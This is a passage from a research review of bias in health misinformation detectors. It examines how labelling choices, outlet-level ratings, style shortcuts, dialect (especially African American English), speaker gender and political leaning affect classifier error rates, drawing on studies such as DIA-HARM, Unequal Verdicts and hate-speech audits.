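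| Training data | Share of examples labelled misinformation | F1 for misinformation on its own test set | Pre-Covid comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets on fake cures and 5G | 30% | 78.7 | 1.7% |
| MisCov19 tweets | 18% | 69.4 | 7.6% |
| Covid-19 rumours from news media and Twitter | 66% | 89.9 | 18.3% |
| CoAID news items | 74% | 91.2 | 62.2% |

The two models with the best test scores did worst on the old comments. One likely reason is that most items in the rumour and CoAID datasets were misinformation, whereas Yoo and KhudaBukhsh checked 5,000 pandemic-era comments by hand and found that only about 1.7% were. A model can also err by relying on isolated words. If "hoax" appears only in false posts during training, the model may flag "this impeachment is a hoax".

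Combining all five datasets did not solve the problem. The resulting model flagged 14.3% of the old comments and 13.6% of a million comments from the pandemic. If 1.7% of the pandemic comments were misinformation, at least seven in eight of the flags on pandemic comments were wrong. Yoo and KhudaBukhsh then added the 500 old comments that the model had flagged most confidently to the training data, labelled as non-misinformation, retrained the model and repeated the process once. After this, the model flagged 0.2% of the old comments and 1.4% of the pandemic ones.

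Comments on cable news are mostly about politics, so false positive rates might be lower in a parenting forum. Yoo and KhudaBukhsh also did not break the false positives down by group. Their audit shows that detectors can fail on ordinary posts unlike those in their training data, so it is reasonable to expect more failures for groups whose everyday conversation differs most from that data. An auditor could test this with the same method by sorting the old comments by dialect and comparing false positive rates, without asking a doctor about any of them.

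### How the labels come about

What a detector learns depends on the question its annotators answered. For *Insta-VAX* (2021), a dataset of Instagram posts about vaccines, crowd workers judged each post's attitude to vaccines and whether it contained misinformation. They reached a clear majority on attitude for 84.9% of posts, but on misinformation for only 75.8%. Two trained coders then reviewed the labels, and of the 1,373 posts labelled anti-vaccine after that review, 272 were labelled as containing no misinformation.

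A detector trained on the attitude labels would learn to flag posts that oppose vaccination without making a false claim about vaccines. An invented example is "After how that hospital treated my mother, they're not giving my kids any shots." People with more reason to distrust hospitals might write more posts like this and so get more false positives. The difference between the two sets of labels has been measured, but its effect on any group is still a hypothesis.

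The order of questions also affects labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes earlier research in which the rates of "hate speech" and "offensive language" labels changed with the order of the two questions, and reports that such choices affect the models trained on the labels. Opinion questions are more sensitive to these effects than factual questions, so labels for check-worthiness or harm are likely to be less stable than labels for whether a claim is false.

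Some posts are hard to label however the labelling instructions are worded. In *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), two experts labelled Reddit posts about cancer. Many of their disagreements were over posts that could be either asking about a false claim or asserting it, and posts that relied on personal experience or alternative treatments. Someone who can't easily see a doctor has more reason to ask strangers, "Is it true that sugar feeds tumours?" If annotators label such questions as misinformation, an underserved community could have more of its posts wrongly flagged. The models that Jiang and colleagues tested also often mistook comments about a false claim for the claim itself. One tweet quoted a headline about mouthwash preventing Covid-19 and called it reckless, but the model labelled the tweet misinformation.

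Annotators' backgrounds can also affect their answers. *A Survey on the Role of Crowds in Combating Online Misinformation* (2023) cites a study of climate claims in which Democrats, men, people aged 26 to 30 and people with more education were more likely to agree with experts. Evidence that annotators misjudge African American English (AAE) comes mainly from studies of hate speech and abusive language, not health.

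Developers usually combine several annotators' answers by averaging or majority vote, and Neumann and colleagues ask whether this itself introduces bias. Suppose a post recommends greta, a lead-based powder sold as a stomach remedy in some Mexican American communities, as safe for babies. Two of ten annotators recognise the name and mark the post as dangerous, but the other eight take greta for a harmless home remedy and outvote them. The detector then learns to treat the claim as safe, and its false negatives affect the community that uses the powder.

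Labelling claims for check-worthiness requires even more judgement. Neumann, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse, but Divisive*, asked 27 US crowd workers how urgently claims needed checking, how much they would interest the general public, how likely they were to harm particular demographic groups, and whether they seemed true. A claim promoting a false cure for sickle cell disease, which in the United States mainly affects Black people, might score low on public interest and high on harm to a group, so the choice of question could determine whether a fact-checker sees it.

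Men supplied 69% of the annotations in that study. Replacing the workers with a language model would not necessarily have corrected the imbalance. When the prompt did not mention gender, the ratings of harm to groups by GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, were closer to men's than to women's, especially on divisive topics. However, the team expected men and women to disagree little about health claims. They included topics such as abortion and immigration because they expected more disagreement there.

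More diverse annotators may not be enough either. In simulations, Neumann and Wolczynski found that a check-worthiness model could concentrate its benefits in majority communities even when its training posts and annotators represented the communities proportionally or equally.

### Labelling whole outlets

Reading every article is slow, so some developers give an article the rating of the outlet that published it. *MMCoVaR* (2021) used outlets' credibility ratings to label 2,593 news articles about Covid-19 vaccines, 958 of them as unreliable. Under this method, an accurate report about a free vaccine clinic gets an "unreliable" label if it appears on a low-rated site. A small community newspaper with no rating contributes no examples.

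In *SoK*, a review of 248 papers on detecting misinformation, Xiao and Mayer (2023) found that the published lists of rated websites favour older and more visible outlets. They cite work by Asr and colleagues showing that a source's overall rating is a poor guide to its individual articles, because the quality of its reporting varies by subject. In another study they cite, the apparent share of misinformation in a set of 2016 election news ranged from 2% to 40%, depending on which reference site the researchers used.

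*Construction of Large-Scale Misinformation Labeled Datasets from Social Media Discourse* (2022), however, found that outlet-based labels for tweets about Covid-19 vaccines generally agreed with labels from people who had inspected the tweets. According to the paper, individual labels can be wrong, but the errors should average out in a large dataset. That works if the errors are random, but if they cluster on outlets that serve one community, more data of the same kind will not remove them.

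### Style as a shortcut

A model trained on these labels may learn a shortcut, meaning that it relies on a surface feature instead of whether a claim is true. For example, if most of the false posts in a training set are informal and most of the accurate ones come from health agencies, a model can do well by flagging informal writing. A parent's accurate but chatty post about a fever would then be a false positive.

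Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, measured how easily detectors learn to judge style instead of truth. They had a language model rewrite the items in 16 misinformation datasets in contrasting styles, such as simple and complex vocabulary. They paired one style with true items and the other with false items in training, then reversed the pairing in the test. BERT's average accuracy fell from 78.1% to 7.0%. A model that judged only truth would have lost little accuracy, so BERT was relying almost entirely on style. Llama 3, which worked from instructions without labelled examples, fell only from 58.8% to 56.9%, but it was much less accurate to begin with.

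Few real datasets link style to truth so closely. In a milder test, Wan and colleagues kept the original wording but selected items so that the link between tone and label in the training data did not hold in the test data. The accuracy of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, fell from 89.7% to 31.0% on a collection of Twitter rumours, but only from 96.1% to 90.2% on ANTiVax, a set of tweets about Covid-19 vaccines. The risk therefore depends heavily on the dataset, and ANTiVax was among the less affected.

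The team also rewrote items to imitate male, female, younger or older authors. Accuracy dropped by only a few points, but this is weak evidence that an author's gender or age matters little, because human judges could hardly tell which kind of author each rewrite was supposed to imitate.

Xiao and Mayer re-ran a neural-network detector that Nasir and colleagues introduced in 2021 and confirmed that it was 99.5% accurate on its main dataset of 45,000 news stories. All the true stories in that dataset came from Reuters, so the network might have learned to recognize Reuters' house style instead of anything about truth. To test this, Xiao and Mayer took 100 recent articles from Reuters and 100 from *The New York Times*. They made half of each set false by changing names, negating verbs and altering statistics, but kept the articles' style.

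The network was right about half the time on both sets, no better than guessing, but it made very different mistakes. Xiao and Mayer treat "true" as the positive result, so their "false positives" are false articles that the network accepted. With misinformation as the positive result, their figures become:

| Outlet | Accurate articles flagged (false positive rate) | False articles missed (false negative rate) | Overall accuracy |
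|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 100% | 2% | 50.7% |
| *The New York Times* | 28.6% | 73.5% | 49.2% |

The network flagged nearly everything from Reuters and let most of *The New York Times* through, whether or not the articles were accurate.

It is puzzling that the network flagged Reuters articles, because a network that had learned to associate Reuters' style with accuracy should have accepted them. Xiao and Mayer's 100% figure also conflicts with their finding that, before any editing, the network correctly accepted 72.7% of the 100 Reuters articles. If it had flagged all 50 of the articles that they later left unedited, it could have accepted at most 50%. The sets are also small, with about 50 accurate and 50 false articles each.

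The replication is reasonable evidence that a detector's errors can depend on an outlet's style, but it does not show that they depend on dialect, because both outlets publish edited, professional SAE. The articles were also not specifically about health, but covered politics, economics, science and entertainment. A detector that reacts to the difference between two newspapers might well react to that between SAE and AAE, but only a test with AAE posts can show this.

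### Looking up the evidence

Detectors that retrieve evidence, and tools that match posts to old fact-checks, depend on a search model to find the right document. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) tested whether dialect affects this search in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*. They used 112,165 answers that doctors had written to patients' questions online, and tested whether six search systems could find the doctor's original answer to each question. Five of the systems compare meanings, represented as lists of numbers, and one compares words.

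Tang and colleagues tested six systems that rank possible answers to a question. A system scored 1 if it ranked the right answer first, 1/2 if second, 1/10 if tenth, and so on. The team took 4,999 questions in Standard American English (SAE) and used software to make three African American English (AAE) versions of each. Every system scored lower on the AAE versions, by 0.023 to 0.051 points on average. The team also compared 647 real questions that contained features of AAE with a similar number in SAE. These gaps were larger, from 0.034 to 0.091 points, and for five of the six systems they were unlikely to be due to chance.

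Some of the African American English (AAE) generated by software is clumsy. One rewritten question begins "Hi docta, how might can that renal functions be monitored", and Tang and colleagues accept that such noise probably exaggerates the effect of dialect. The real questions also differ in subject between dialects, with more of the AAE ones about periods and babies. The comparisons using rewritten and real questions agree, so a real dialect effect is the most likely explanation. Differences in vocabulary explained little of the gap between the paired versions.

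Tang and colleagues provide the clearest demonstration of a dialect gap in a component that health misinformation detectors use, but they did not test any system's verdicts on false claims. A fact-checking system that reads only the first few search results could miss the best evidence more often when a post is in African American English. It is unknown how often this would change the system's verdict.

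### What counts as true

Even a perfect search depends on the medical literature and official guidance available at the time, and guidance changes. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did not recommend that healthy people wear masks in public until early April 2020. A detector trained on labels from March would flag "Everyone should wear a mask at the store" in May, when the flag would be a false positive. Such a change causes errors on everyone's posts. It would become a bias against a group if that group wrote more about the subject, or if developers updated labels in its language later than in others. Both possibilities are plausible but unmeasured.

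Researchers can limit the problem by tying their definition of misinformation to a specific period. *Parents' Multiperspective Views and Misinformation About COVID-19 Mitigation Measures*, a study of school board meetings in Tennessee, counted a statement as misinformation if it was presented as fact but contradicted public health guidance in effect in August and September 2021. It did not count opinions based on values unless they included a false factual claim.

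A detector can err more on a group's posts when the medical evidence about that group is thin. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* cites a study by Manrai and colleagues of a genetic reference database with too few people of African ancestry. Because of this gap, harmless gene variants were misclassified as causes of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. As a hypothetical example, suppose a Black patient had posted, "That heart gene they warned my family about is harmless." Even if the patient was right, a detector relying on the best evidence available at the time would have flagged the post, and an audit using the same evidence would have counted the flag as correct.

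Accurate accounts of medical racism can resemble conspiracy claims, so a detector might flag them as misinformation. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service studied Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, and withheld effective treatment from them. A post saying "The government let Black men die of syphilis for decades just to study them" would therefore be accurate. Yoo and KhudaBukhsh's improved detector scored a comment accusing the US government of bioterrorism through its National Institutes of Health as very likely misinformation. Both the post and the comment accuse federal health authorities of deliberately harming people. A detector that had learned to treat such accusations as a sign of misinformation would flag the accurate post. This risk has been argued for but has not been demonstrated.

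Labelling rules can add to the risk. The anticontent audit included tweets on fake cures and 5G from *The Role of the Crowd in Countering Misinformation* (Micallef, He and colleagues, 2020). That paper counted "decontextualized truths" as misinformation, and Jiang and colleagues used nearly the same rule. The rule is defensible because a true fact can mislead, but it requires annotators to decide how much context a post about Tuskegee needs when it appears in a thread on Covid-19 vaccines. Annotators who know that history well may decide differently from those who don't.

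### Biased claims that may be true

Dori-Hacohen, Montenegro and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness via AI*, worry about harmful claims that a test of truth would let through. They coin the word "bisinformation" for biased information, whether or not it is false. In their example, a statement that an illness is more common in one racial group can be strictly true, but if it doesn't mention causes such as racism or unequal incomes, a reader may conclude that the difference is biological. Other bisinformation is false, such as the "salt gene" hypothesis, a long-debunked genetic explanation for high blood pressure among Black Americans.

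They argue that medical schools still teach some of this material and that it spreads from there to websites and social media. If so, a detector that treats medical sources as reliable could learn their biases along with their facts. Their position paper has no measurements, and they say that nobody had yet studied health bisinformation computationally on a large scale.

Tiderman, Sanchez Mercedes and colleagues (2023) later collected more than six million tweets that mentioned both gender and mental health for *Towards Detecting Cascades of Biased Medical Claims on Twitter*. They used one model to pick out medical claims and another to estimate how likely each claim was to be biased, then compared the 10% of claims with the highest bias scores with the 10% with the lowest. The median high-scoring claim took 145 minutes to reach 100 retweets, compared with 822 minutes for the median low-scoring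 claim. Among high-scoring claims, the 1% that spread furthest reached at least 500 users, compared with at least 40 among low-scoring claims.

These differences are large, but bias may not have caused them. The bias model learned from only 83 biased excerpts, all from medical school course materials, and the team could not check its accuracy on tweets. In the team's own examples, a statement that there are only two genders scored high, and a technical sentence about stress hormones and RNA in sperm scored low. A heated political statement would probably score higher than a laboratory finding whether or not it was biased. The team also did not sort claims into true and false, so the study can't show how many of the biased claims a misinformation detector would miss.

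### Is there a better standard than expert consensus?

Researchers disagree about how far to trust official positions. *Defining Health Misinformation*, an analysis of how recent literature uses the term, found that most authors apply it to information that is false or diverges from scientific evidence. When the evidence is missing or conflicting, some would defer to expert or institutional consensus, while others warn that these sources aren't always reliable. *Strategies for Effective Public Health Communication in a Complex Information Environment* notes that consensus can also be hard to find. *Attitudes toward free speech, content moderation, and punishment of misinformation spreaders* acknowledges that there may be none early in a pandemic, and that officials may present a policy as established science and accuse those who doubt it of spreading misinformation. It treats unjustified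 censorship as a separate issue from the lack of consensus.

The main reply to these doubts is that a detector can't learn without labels, and labels need some standard. Without expert consensus, developers would have to rely on popular opinion or their own judgement, and both are likely to serve small groups worse. Crowd votes alone did much worse than trained models in Kolluri, Liu and Murthy's Covid-19 study, and a majority can outvote the few people who know what greta contains. Experts can also correct their consensus, and it was researchers who found the mistake about heart genes.

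*Health misinformation*, a research protocol, says that Vraga and Bode's 2020 definition of misinformation, which relies on the best evidence available at the time, allows for such corrections. Expert consensus is a strong standard for well-studied questions, such as whether the measles vaccine gives children measles. It is weaker for claims about a group when few of its members took part in the research, and a developer could reasonably label those claims "unsettled" instead of false.

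Sepulvado and Burke-Garcia describe a NORC project on Covid-19 vaccines in which a model identifies a post's rhetorical strategy, such as stressing uncertainty about safety or appealing to an authority, rather than judging whether the post is true. This works better when the science is changing, but accurate posts use the same strategies. For example, a Black parent who writes that a drug trial included few Black children is stressing uncertainty about safety, and may be right. The two researchers warn that a list of strategies could leave out the ways some groups communicate.

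## What have tests of health and misinformation classifiers found?

Developers of health misinformation detectors usually report one overall score. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) describes a fine-tuned BERT model that reached 100% accuracy on Reddit posts about tanning and 99.56% on posts about essential oils. Two medical students labelled the posts, which all came from dermatology forums. These scores don't show how well the model would classify posts by people who never use those forums.

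Few studies have compared classifiers' errors across groups, and each covers only part of the problem. One tested a health task in African American English (AAE) but did not look at whether posts were true. Another tested misinformation classifiers on material in 50 English dialects, including health claims. The others compared errors between men and women, or between left-leaning and right-leaning news.

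### Flu tweets in African American English

Public health agencies can follow a flu season by counting tweets about it, which requires a classifier to identify those tweets. Lwowski and Rios (2021), in *The risk of racial bias while tracking influenza-related content on social media*, tested whether these classifiers work as well in AAE as in Standard American English (SAE). In their two datasets of tweets, AAE made up 2% to 5% of the examples in each class.

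UTSA's *Experts find bias in disease-tracking algorithms that analyze social media* (2020), a news item from the University of Texas at San Antonio, where the two researchers worked, describes four tasks for the classifiers: finding tweets about flu, separating reports of an infection from general awareness, working out whether users were writing about themselves or someone else, and finding tweets about vaccines. None of these tasks involves judging whether a tweet is true. "Got my flu shot today" and "The flu shot gave me the flu" both count as vaccine tweets, although only the second makes a false claim. In this study, a false positive is a tweet that the classifier wrongly puts in a category, and a false negative is one that it wrongly leaves out.

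Lwowski and Rios compared three types of model. The simplest, a linear support vector machine, adds up weighted features of a tweet, much as a word-counting detector does. The other two are neural networks. A convolutional network detects informative sequences of neighbouring words, and a bidirectional long short-term memory network reads the tweet in both directions, retaining information from the words it has already read.

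All three models had different error rates for African American English and Standard American English on both datasets. False positive rates differed by 1 to 35 percentage points, and false negative rates by 1 to 23 points. The neural networks were more accurate overall but generally less fair than the linear model. The least fair model could also differ between datasets, so developers can't avoid the problem just by choosing a particular type of model.

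The largest gaps probably overstate the typical one. Suppose a test set has 1,000 tweets in a class, 20 to 50 of them in AAE. The margin of error on a 20% error rate would be about 11 points either way with 50 AAE tweets, and about 18 with 20. Chance could easily explain a 1-point gap, but much less easily a 35-point one. However, the 35-point gap is the largest result from many combinations of model, features and dataset, and the largest of many noisy results tends to be too high. UTSA's account also lists small samples as a limitation.

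Lwowski and Rios also tested the models on a balanced dataset, which they made by undersampling, or discarding examples from the larger group. Balancing helps to show whether a model errs more on AAE only because it has seen so little of it. If so, equal numbers should narrow the gap. But where AAE makes up 5% of a class, matching the numbers means discarding about 95% of the SAE tweets, and where it makes up 2%, about 98%. A model trained on the remainder may do worse on both dialects, so an auditor should check whether a smaller gap comes from fewer errors on AAE or more errors on SAE.

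If a misinformation detector's topic filter misses more flu tweets in AAE, the detector won't check those tweets for false claims, but it also won't wrongly label the accurate ones. Lwowski and Rios showed that a topic filter can miss more tweets in one dialect than in another, but they did not test the later steps of detection.

### False claims in 50 English dialects

In *DIA-HARM*, Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of misinformation classifiers themselves. They rewrote items from nine existing datasets of true and false claims in 50 varieties of English, including varieties of AAE, Chicano English, Jamaican English and Nigerian English. Two of the datasets, CoAID and MM-COVID, are about health. The others cover politics, social media rumours and mixed topics, and one includes text written by language models.

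A program called Multi-VALUE did the rewriting with 189 grammatical rules, applying each rule more often in dialects where the feature is more common. For example, it changed "will join forces" to "finna join forces", because "finna" marks the future in African American English. The final collection has 194,960 items, with roughly 3,000 to 4,200 per dialect.

Lucas and colleagues first tested ten classifiers trained only on SAE. On human-written items, nine of the ten did worse in dialect, with F1 falling by 1.4 to 3.6 points. The tenth, CT-BERT, a version of BERT with extra training on Covid-19 tweets, improved by 11.4 points. The team suspects this was due to a mismatch between those tweets and the news articles in the test. CT-BERT scored only about 86% on the original SAE text and 97% in dialect, so the gain reflects its unusually low SAE score more than any advantage for dialect speakers.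 On AI-written items, detection stayed stable or improved slightly in dialect.

F1 hides which error became more common, so the team also compared error rates with those on SAE. The changes varied with how the classifiers had learned:

| Training and test material | Error that rose | Average rise | Dialects affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE only, tested on human-written items | False negatives | 1.4 points | 33 of 50 |
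| SAE only, tested on AI-written items | False positives | 0.6 points | 50 of 50 |
| Dialect versions only | False positives | 4.7 points | 43 of 50 |
| SAE and dialect versions together | False positives | 11.3 points | 50 of 50 |
| Language models without training examples | False positives | 8.3 points | 48 of 48 |

Results varied widely between models. When the test mixed human-written and AI-written items, false negative rates rose by 5.1 points on average, mostly because they rose by 27.1 points for RoBERTa and 29.1 points for XLM-R. mDeBERTa, which was pretrained on many languages, scored about 97% without training on any dialect versions. A platform's choice of model could therefore matter more to dialect speakers than the average gap suggests.

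Training on dialect versions was the main remedy tested, and it had mixed results. It raised RoBERTa's F1 from 87.3% to 97.1%, but made little difference to most of the other language models and lowered the scores of all three older neural networks. F1 alone also doesn't show that this training changed the kinds of errors classifiers made, and therefore whom those errors would affect. Most classifiers trained only on SAE missed more of the false human-written items in dialect, while most of those trained on dialect wrongly flagged more of the accurate ones. The largest increase was in an older network called dEFEND, where training on SAE and dialect together raised the false positive rate by 43.5 points.

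Of the 31,189 errors that the team traced to dialect, 27,020 were false positives and 4,169 were false negatives. These counts seem to conflict with the first row of the table because, unlike rates, they depend on how many accurate and false items the test contains and on which models it covers. Tweets made up a third of the test data but 71.7% of the false positives. The classifiers gave 81.4% of the false positives a score above 0.95, so raising the threshold would remove few of them unless the operator set it so high that the classifier caught hardly any misinformation.

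Lucas and colleagues also gave six language models the task without any training examples. The best, Mistral-7B, had an F1 of 78.3% in dialect, 11 points below its SAE score, and Gemma-3-1B fell by 27.4 points to 48.4%. The models often failed to answer. The team also reports that Mistral-7B missed 99.3% of false items in dialect. This is hard to reconcile with its F1 of 78.3%, because missing that many would limit its F1, averaged over true and false items, to about 51%. The team may have counted missing answers differently in the two figures. All six models are small, with one to eight billion parameters, and far weaker than the best models available in late 2026.

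Giving one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, worked examples in SAE narrowed the gap between SAE and dialect from 63.0 points to 18.8. Unexpectedly, the same examples rewritten in the matching dialect narrowed it only to 57.3. The team concludes that the model had trouble understanding the dialect in the examples as well as in the claims, though awkward rewriting could have had the same effect.

The main uncertainty is how well the rewritten text represents real dialects. Earlier research found that native speakers accepted more than 95% of Multi-VALUE's output. However, the team's own measure of whether the features in a sentence suit its dialect averaged only 0.20 for human-written items and 0.10 for AI-written ones. Either many sentences are poor examples of their dialects, or the language model used to check them missed some features. The team gives "Our democracys are" as an example of a successful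 rewrite, but many readers would see it as a typing error, and a classifier may react to it as one.

The quality checks may also have distorted the results for dialects close to SAE. Only 71.4% of the Chicano English items passed, the lowest share of any dialect. Lucas and colleagues think their automatic measures, which were built mostly on SAE, penalize subtle differences. A simpler explanation is that two of the checks reject sentences that the rewriting barely changed, and a dialect close to SAE would produce many of these. If so, the test left out the sentences that look the same in Chicano English and SAE, and it may overstate how often a Chicano English speaker would get a different verdict.

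Lucas and colleagues argue that the gaps they measured are a lower bound, because real dialect writing also differs in vocabulary and in how people build an argument. That is plausible, but errors in the rewriting could also have made the gaps look larger than they are. They know of no dataset of false claims that people originally wrote in a dialect other than SAE, so nobody can yet check which effect is larger. The main results also combine health claims with politics and rumours. They are good evidence that grammar alone can change how a misinformation classifier labels a claim, but weaker evidence of how large the gap is for AAE speakers who post about health.

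### The speaker's gender

A classifier's verdict may also depend on information about the speaker. In *Unequal Verdicts*, Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) gave six language models 8,243 short statements that PolitiFact had checked, mostly from public figures. Each statement was shown in three versions, with a neutral, male or female form of the speaker's job title, such as "Assembly Member", "Assemblyman" or "Assemblywoman". The models had to answer "true" or "false". The team removed statements that gave away the speaker's gender, so only the title differed between versions.

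All six models changed some of their verdicts depending on whether the speaker was described as male, female or neither. For example, GPT-4.1 Mini correctly called a claim that Abraham Lincoln tried to arm the slaves false when it came from a "Judge" or a "Female Judge", but true when it came from a "Male Judge". Between the male and female versions, 6.5% to 23.6% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. Across all three versions, the share ranged from 9.79% for Qwen-3 14B to 35.13% for Llama-3.2 3B. Five of the six models were less consistent on true statements than on false ones.

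These figures probably overstate the effect of gender. The models ran at their default settings, which usually include some randomness, so answers to the same prompt can vary between runs. Small changes in wording can also alter an answer for reasons unrelated to gender. GPT-4.1 Mini's neutral version disagreed with both of the others on 7.42% of statements, compared with about 3% for the male or female version. Chalehchaleh and colleagues suggest that explicit gender words trigger the model's safety training and make it more consistent. But the same pattern could arise because "Male Judge" and "Female Judge" resemble each other more than either resembles "Judge".

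Changes that favour one gender are better evidence of bias, because random changes should roughly cancel out. For Gemma-3 12B and two versions of Llama, switching from a male to a female title changed more verdicts from false to true than from true to false, and the difference was 2.2 or 2.3% of all statements. Phi-4 14B and Qwen-3 14B showed the opposite pattern, with a difference of less than 1%. The equalised odds gap, which is the larger of the differences in the two error rates between male and female titles, was at most 2.81 points, and only 0.52 points for GPT-4.1 Mini. These gaps are small and do not consistently disadvantage women. The team did not test a remedy, but an operator could remove this cue by leaving the job title out of the prompt.

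Two other studies looked at the gender of the people in the text. Sobhani and Delany, as cited by Chalehchaleh and colleagues, found that fake news datasets contained more texts associated with men than with women, and that BERT-based classifiers trained on those datasets did better on the texts associated with men. In *Tracing Bias for Fairer Content-Based Misinformation Detection*, Russo, Merenda and colleagues (2025) found stark gender and geographic biases, on average, in the datasets they evaluated, including an overrepresentation of men.

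Russo and colleagues then changed words in the training data that indicate a demographic group. Models fine-tuned on the altered data scored higher on fairness. This suggests that part of the bias comes from the training examples and that developers can reduce it without collecting new ones. Like rewriting posts in another dialect, this method requires care with health claims, because changing a word can make a true claim false.

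### Left-leaning and right-leaning news

The most detailed tests of a remedy concern political leaning. The studies show how much an audit depends on its measure and its labels, although left-leaning and right-leaning outlets are not underserved communities. In *Toward Fairness in Misinformation Detection Algorithms* (2022), Park, Ellezhuthil and colleagues used about 102,000 news articles, 37,500 from left-leaning sources and 64,500 from right-leaning ones. They labeled each article with the credibility rating that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had given its source. They trained five standard classifiers on features such as length, emotional tone and pronoun use.

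Each classifier's accuracy on left-leaning and right-leaning articles differed by less than 4 points, and neither group was consistently classified more accurately. The team also measured disparate impact, which is the share of right-leaning articles that a classifier labels credible divided by the same share for left-leaning articles. A value of 1 means equal shares, and US law often treats a value below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. The five classifiers scored between 0.60 and 0.74, so by this measure all of them were biased against the right.

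The labels explain much of this result. By the team's list of sources, about 71% of the left-leaning articles came from outlets rated credible, compared with 39% of the right-leaning ones. A classifier that reproduced every label would therefore have a disparate impact of about 0.55, worse than any of the five. Two websites, the Drudge Report and Instapundit, supplied 87% of the right-leaning articles labelled false, so decisions about how to rate them largely determined the difference. Disparate impact doesn't measure whether those decisions were right.

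To reduce the gap, Park and colleagues used Reject Option Classification, which changes labels only for articles that score near the classifier's threshold. It labelled right-leaning articles in that range "real" and left-leaning ones "fake". For the most accurate classifier, disparate impact rose from 0.60 to 0.93, while accuracy, measured against NewsGuard's ratings, fell from 87.85% to 82.67%. In a health misinformation detector, the same method could let false claims through in one group and flag accurate posts in another, and the operator would need to know which group each post belonged to.

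In a second study, Park, Mergerson and colleagues (2023) checked how accurate the source ratings were. For *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies*, two journalism PhD students individually assessed 1,000 articles from February 2018. After dropping articles that were neutral, unverifiable or not about US politics, they judged 516 of the remaining 706 mostly true and 190 either mostly false or a mixture of true and false. The source ratings matched these judgements only 51% of the time. Bipartisan Report was rated "fake", but the students judged only 12 of its 76 articles false or mixed.

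This casts doubt on the accuracy figures in the first study. Its training and test sets came from the same outlets, so the best classifier may have scored 87.85% partly by recognising each outlet's writing style, which would work even if the rating was wrong for many articles. With labels for individual articles, the same type of classifier was right on only 74.5% of articles. It was right on 81.5% of liberal articles and 65.9% of conservative ones, a gap of 15.56 points. Disparate impact was now nearly perfect, at 1.03, so the two studies found opposite problems with similar methods.

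Labeling every article true would produce almost the same accuracy gap as the classifier. By the team's counts, that approach would be right on 80.3% of the liberal articles and 64.0% of the conservative ones, a gap of about 16 points. The classifier seems to have learned little beyond the fact that most articles were true. Park and colleagues say that it clearly beats a baseline of 58.9%, but this figure appears to come from a table that swaps the numbers of true and false conservative articles. The correct baseline is above 70%.

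The researchers tried two remedies on this classifier. Reject Option Classification narrowed the accuracy gap to 9.71 points but lowered overall accuracy to 70.7%. Disparate Impact Remover worked better. It adjusts features such as article length before training, so that their values have a similar spread for liberal and conservative articles. The gap fell to 2.39 points and overall accuracy rose slightly, to 75.2%. These figures imply that accuracy rose by about eight points or more on conservative articles and fell by at least five on liberal ones. This is a better trade-off than the first study's, but with only 706 articles, the figures may well differ elsewhere.

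### Groups without a direct test

A search for audits from 2025 and 2026 found none that compared a health misinformation detector's errors by disability or by authors' self-reported race, and none that compared errors by gender specifically on health claims. Error rates may differ between these groups, but the size and direction of any differences are unknown. Tests of hate speech and emotion classifiers cover dialect and race more fully, but those classifiers make different judgements from health misinformation detectors.

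Research on dialect comes closest to a direct answer. Lucas and colleagues have released their rewritten items, so other researchers should be able to run a detector on the CoAID and MM-COVID portions and compare its errors on SAE and AAE versions of health claims alone. This test would still use rewritten text instead of real health posts by AAE speakers.

| Study | Concerns health? | Concerns misinformation? | Concerns minority groups? |
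|---|---|---|---|
| Lwowski and Rios | Yes, flu tweets | No | Yes, AAE |
| Lucas and colleagues | Partly, two of nine datasets | Yes | Yes, 50 dialects, including AAE, in rewritten text |
| Chalehchaleh and colleagues | No, political statements | Yes | No, compares men and women |
| Russo and colleagues | Not specifically | Yes | Partly, gender and geography |
| Park and colleagues (2022) | Not specifically | Yes, by outlet | No, political leaning |
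| Park and colleagues (2023) | No, US politics | Yes, by article | No, political leaning |

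## What does research on other text classifiers show about dialect?

Researchers have studied dialect bias most closely in hate-speech detection, often with real tweets in African American English (AAE) instead of rewritten ones. Whether their findings apply to health posts depends largely on what causes the bias.

### Hate speech

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two collections of tweets used to train many detectors. Crowd workers had labelled about 25,000 tweets in the first as hate speech, offensive or neither, and about 100,000 in the second as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. The team used Blodgett and colleagues' dialect model to score each tweet for African American English. Tweets with higher scores were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in the first collection (correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the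 second (0.35).

Some of this link may come from how developers found the tweets. They began the smaller collection by searching for 1,000 terms from a hate speech database, and some words that outsiders use as slurs are ordinary among Black speakers. Classifiers also mislabel other AAE expressions. Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's parent company, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%, although AAE speakers understand both as harmless.

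Sap and colleagues then trained a neural network on each collection and tested it on tweets they had held back. They compared AAE with "white-aligned" English, the vocabulary that the dialect model links to white neighbourhoods.

| Training collection | Error | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | Wrongly labelled offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 25,000 tweets | Hateful or offensive, but passed as harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
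| 100,000 tweets | Wrongly labelled abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 100,000 tweets | Hateful, abusive or spam, but passed as harmless | 4.2% | 30.5% |

Overall accuracy did not reveal this. The first network was right on 94.3% of AAE tweets and only 87.5% of white-aligned ones. For AAE tweets, an accuracy of 94.3% and a false positive rate of 46.3% can both be true only if annotators had labelled at least 88% of the test tweets offensive. A network that called nearly all of them offensive would therefore usually agree with the annotators. The false positive rate is based only on the small share of AAE tweets that annotators had labelled harmless. It may also be too low, because it leaves out any harmless tweets that annotators had wrongly labelled offensive.

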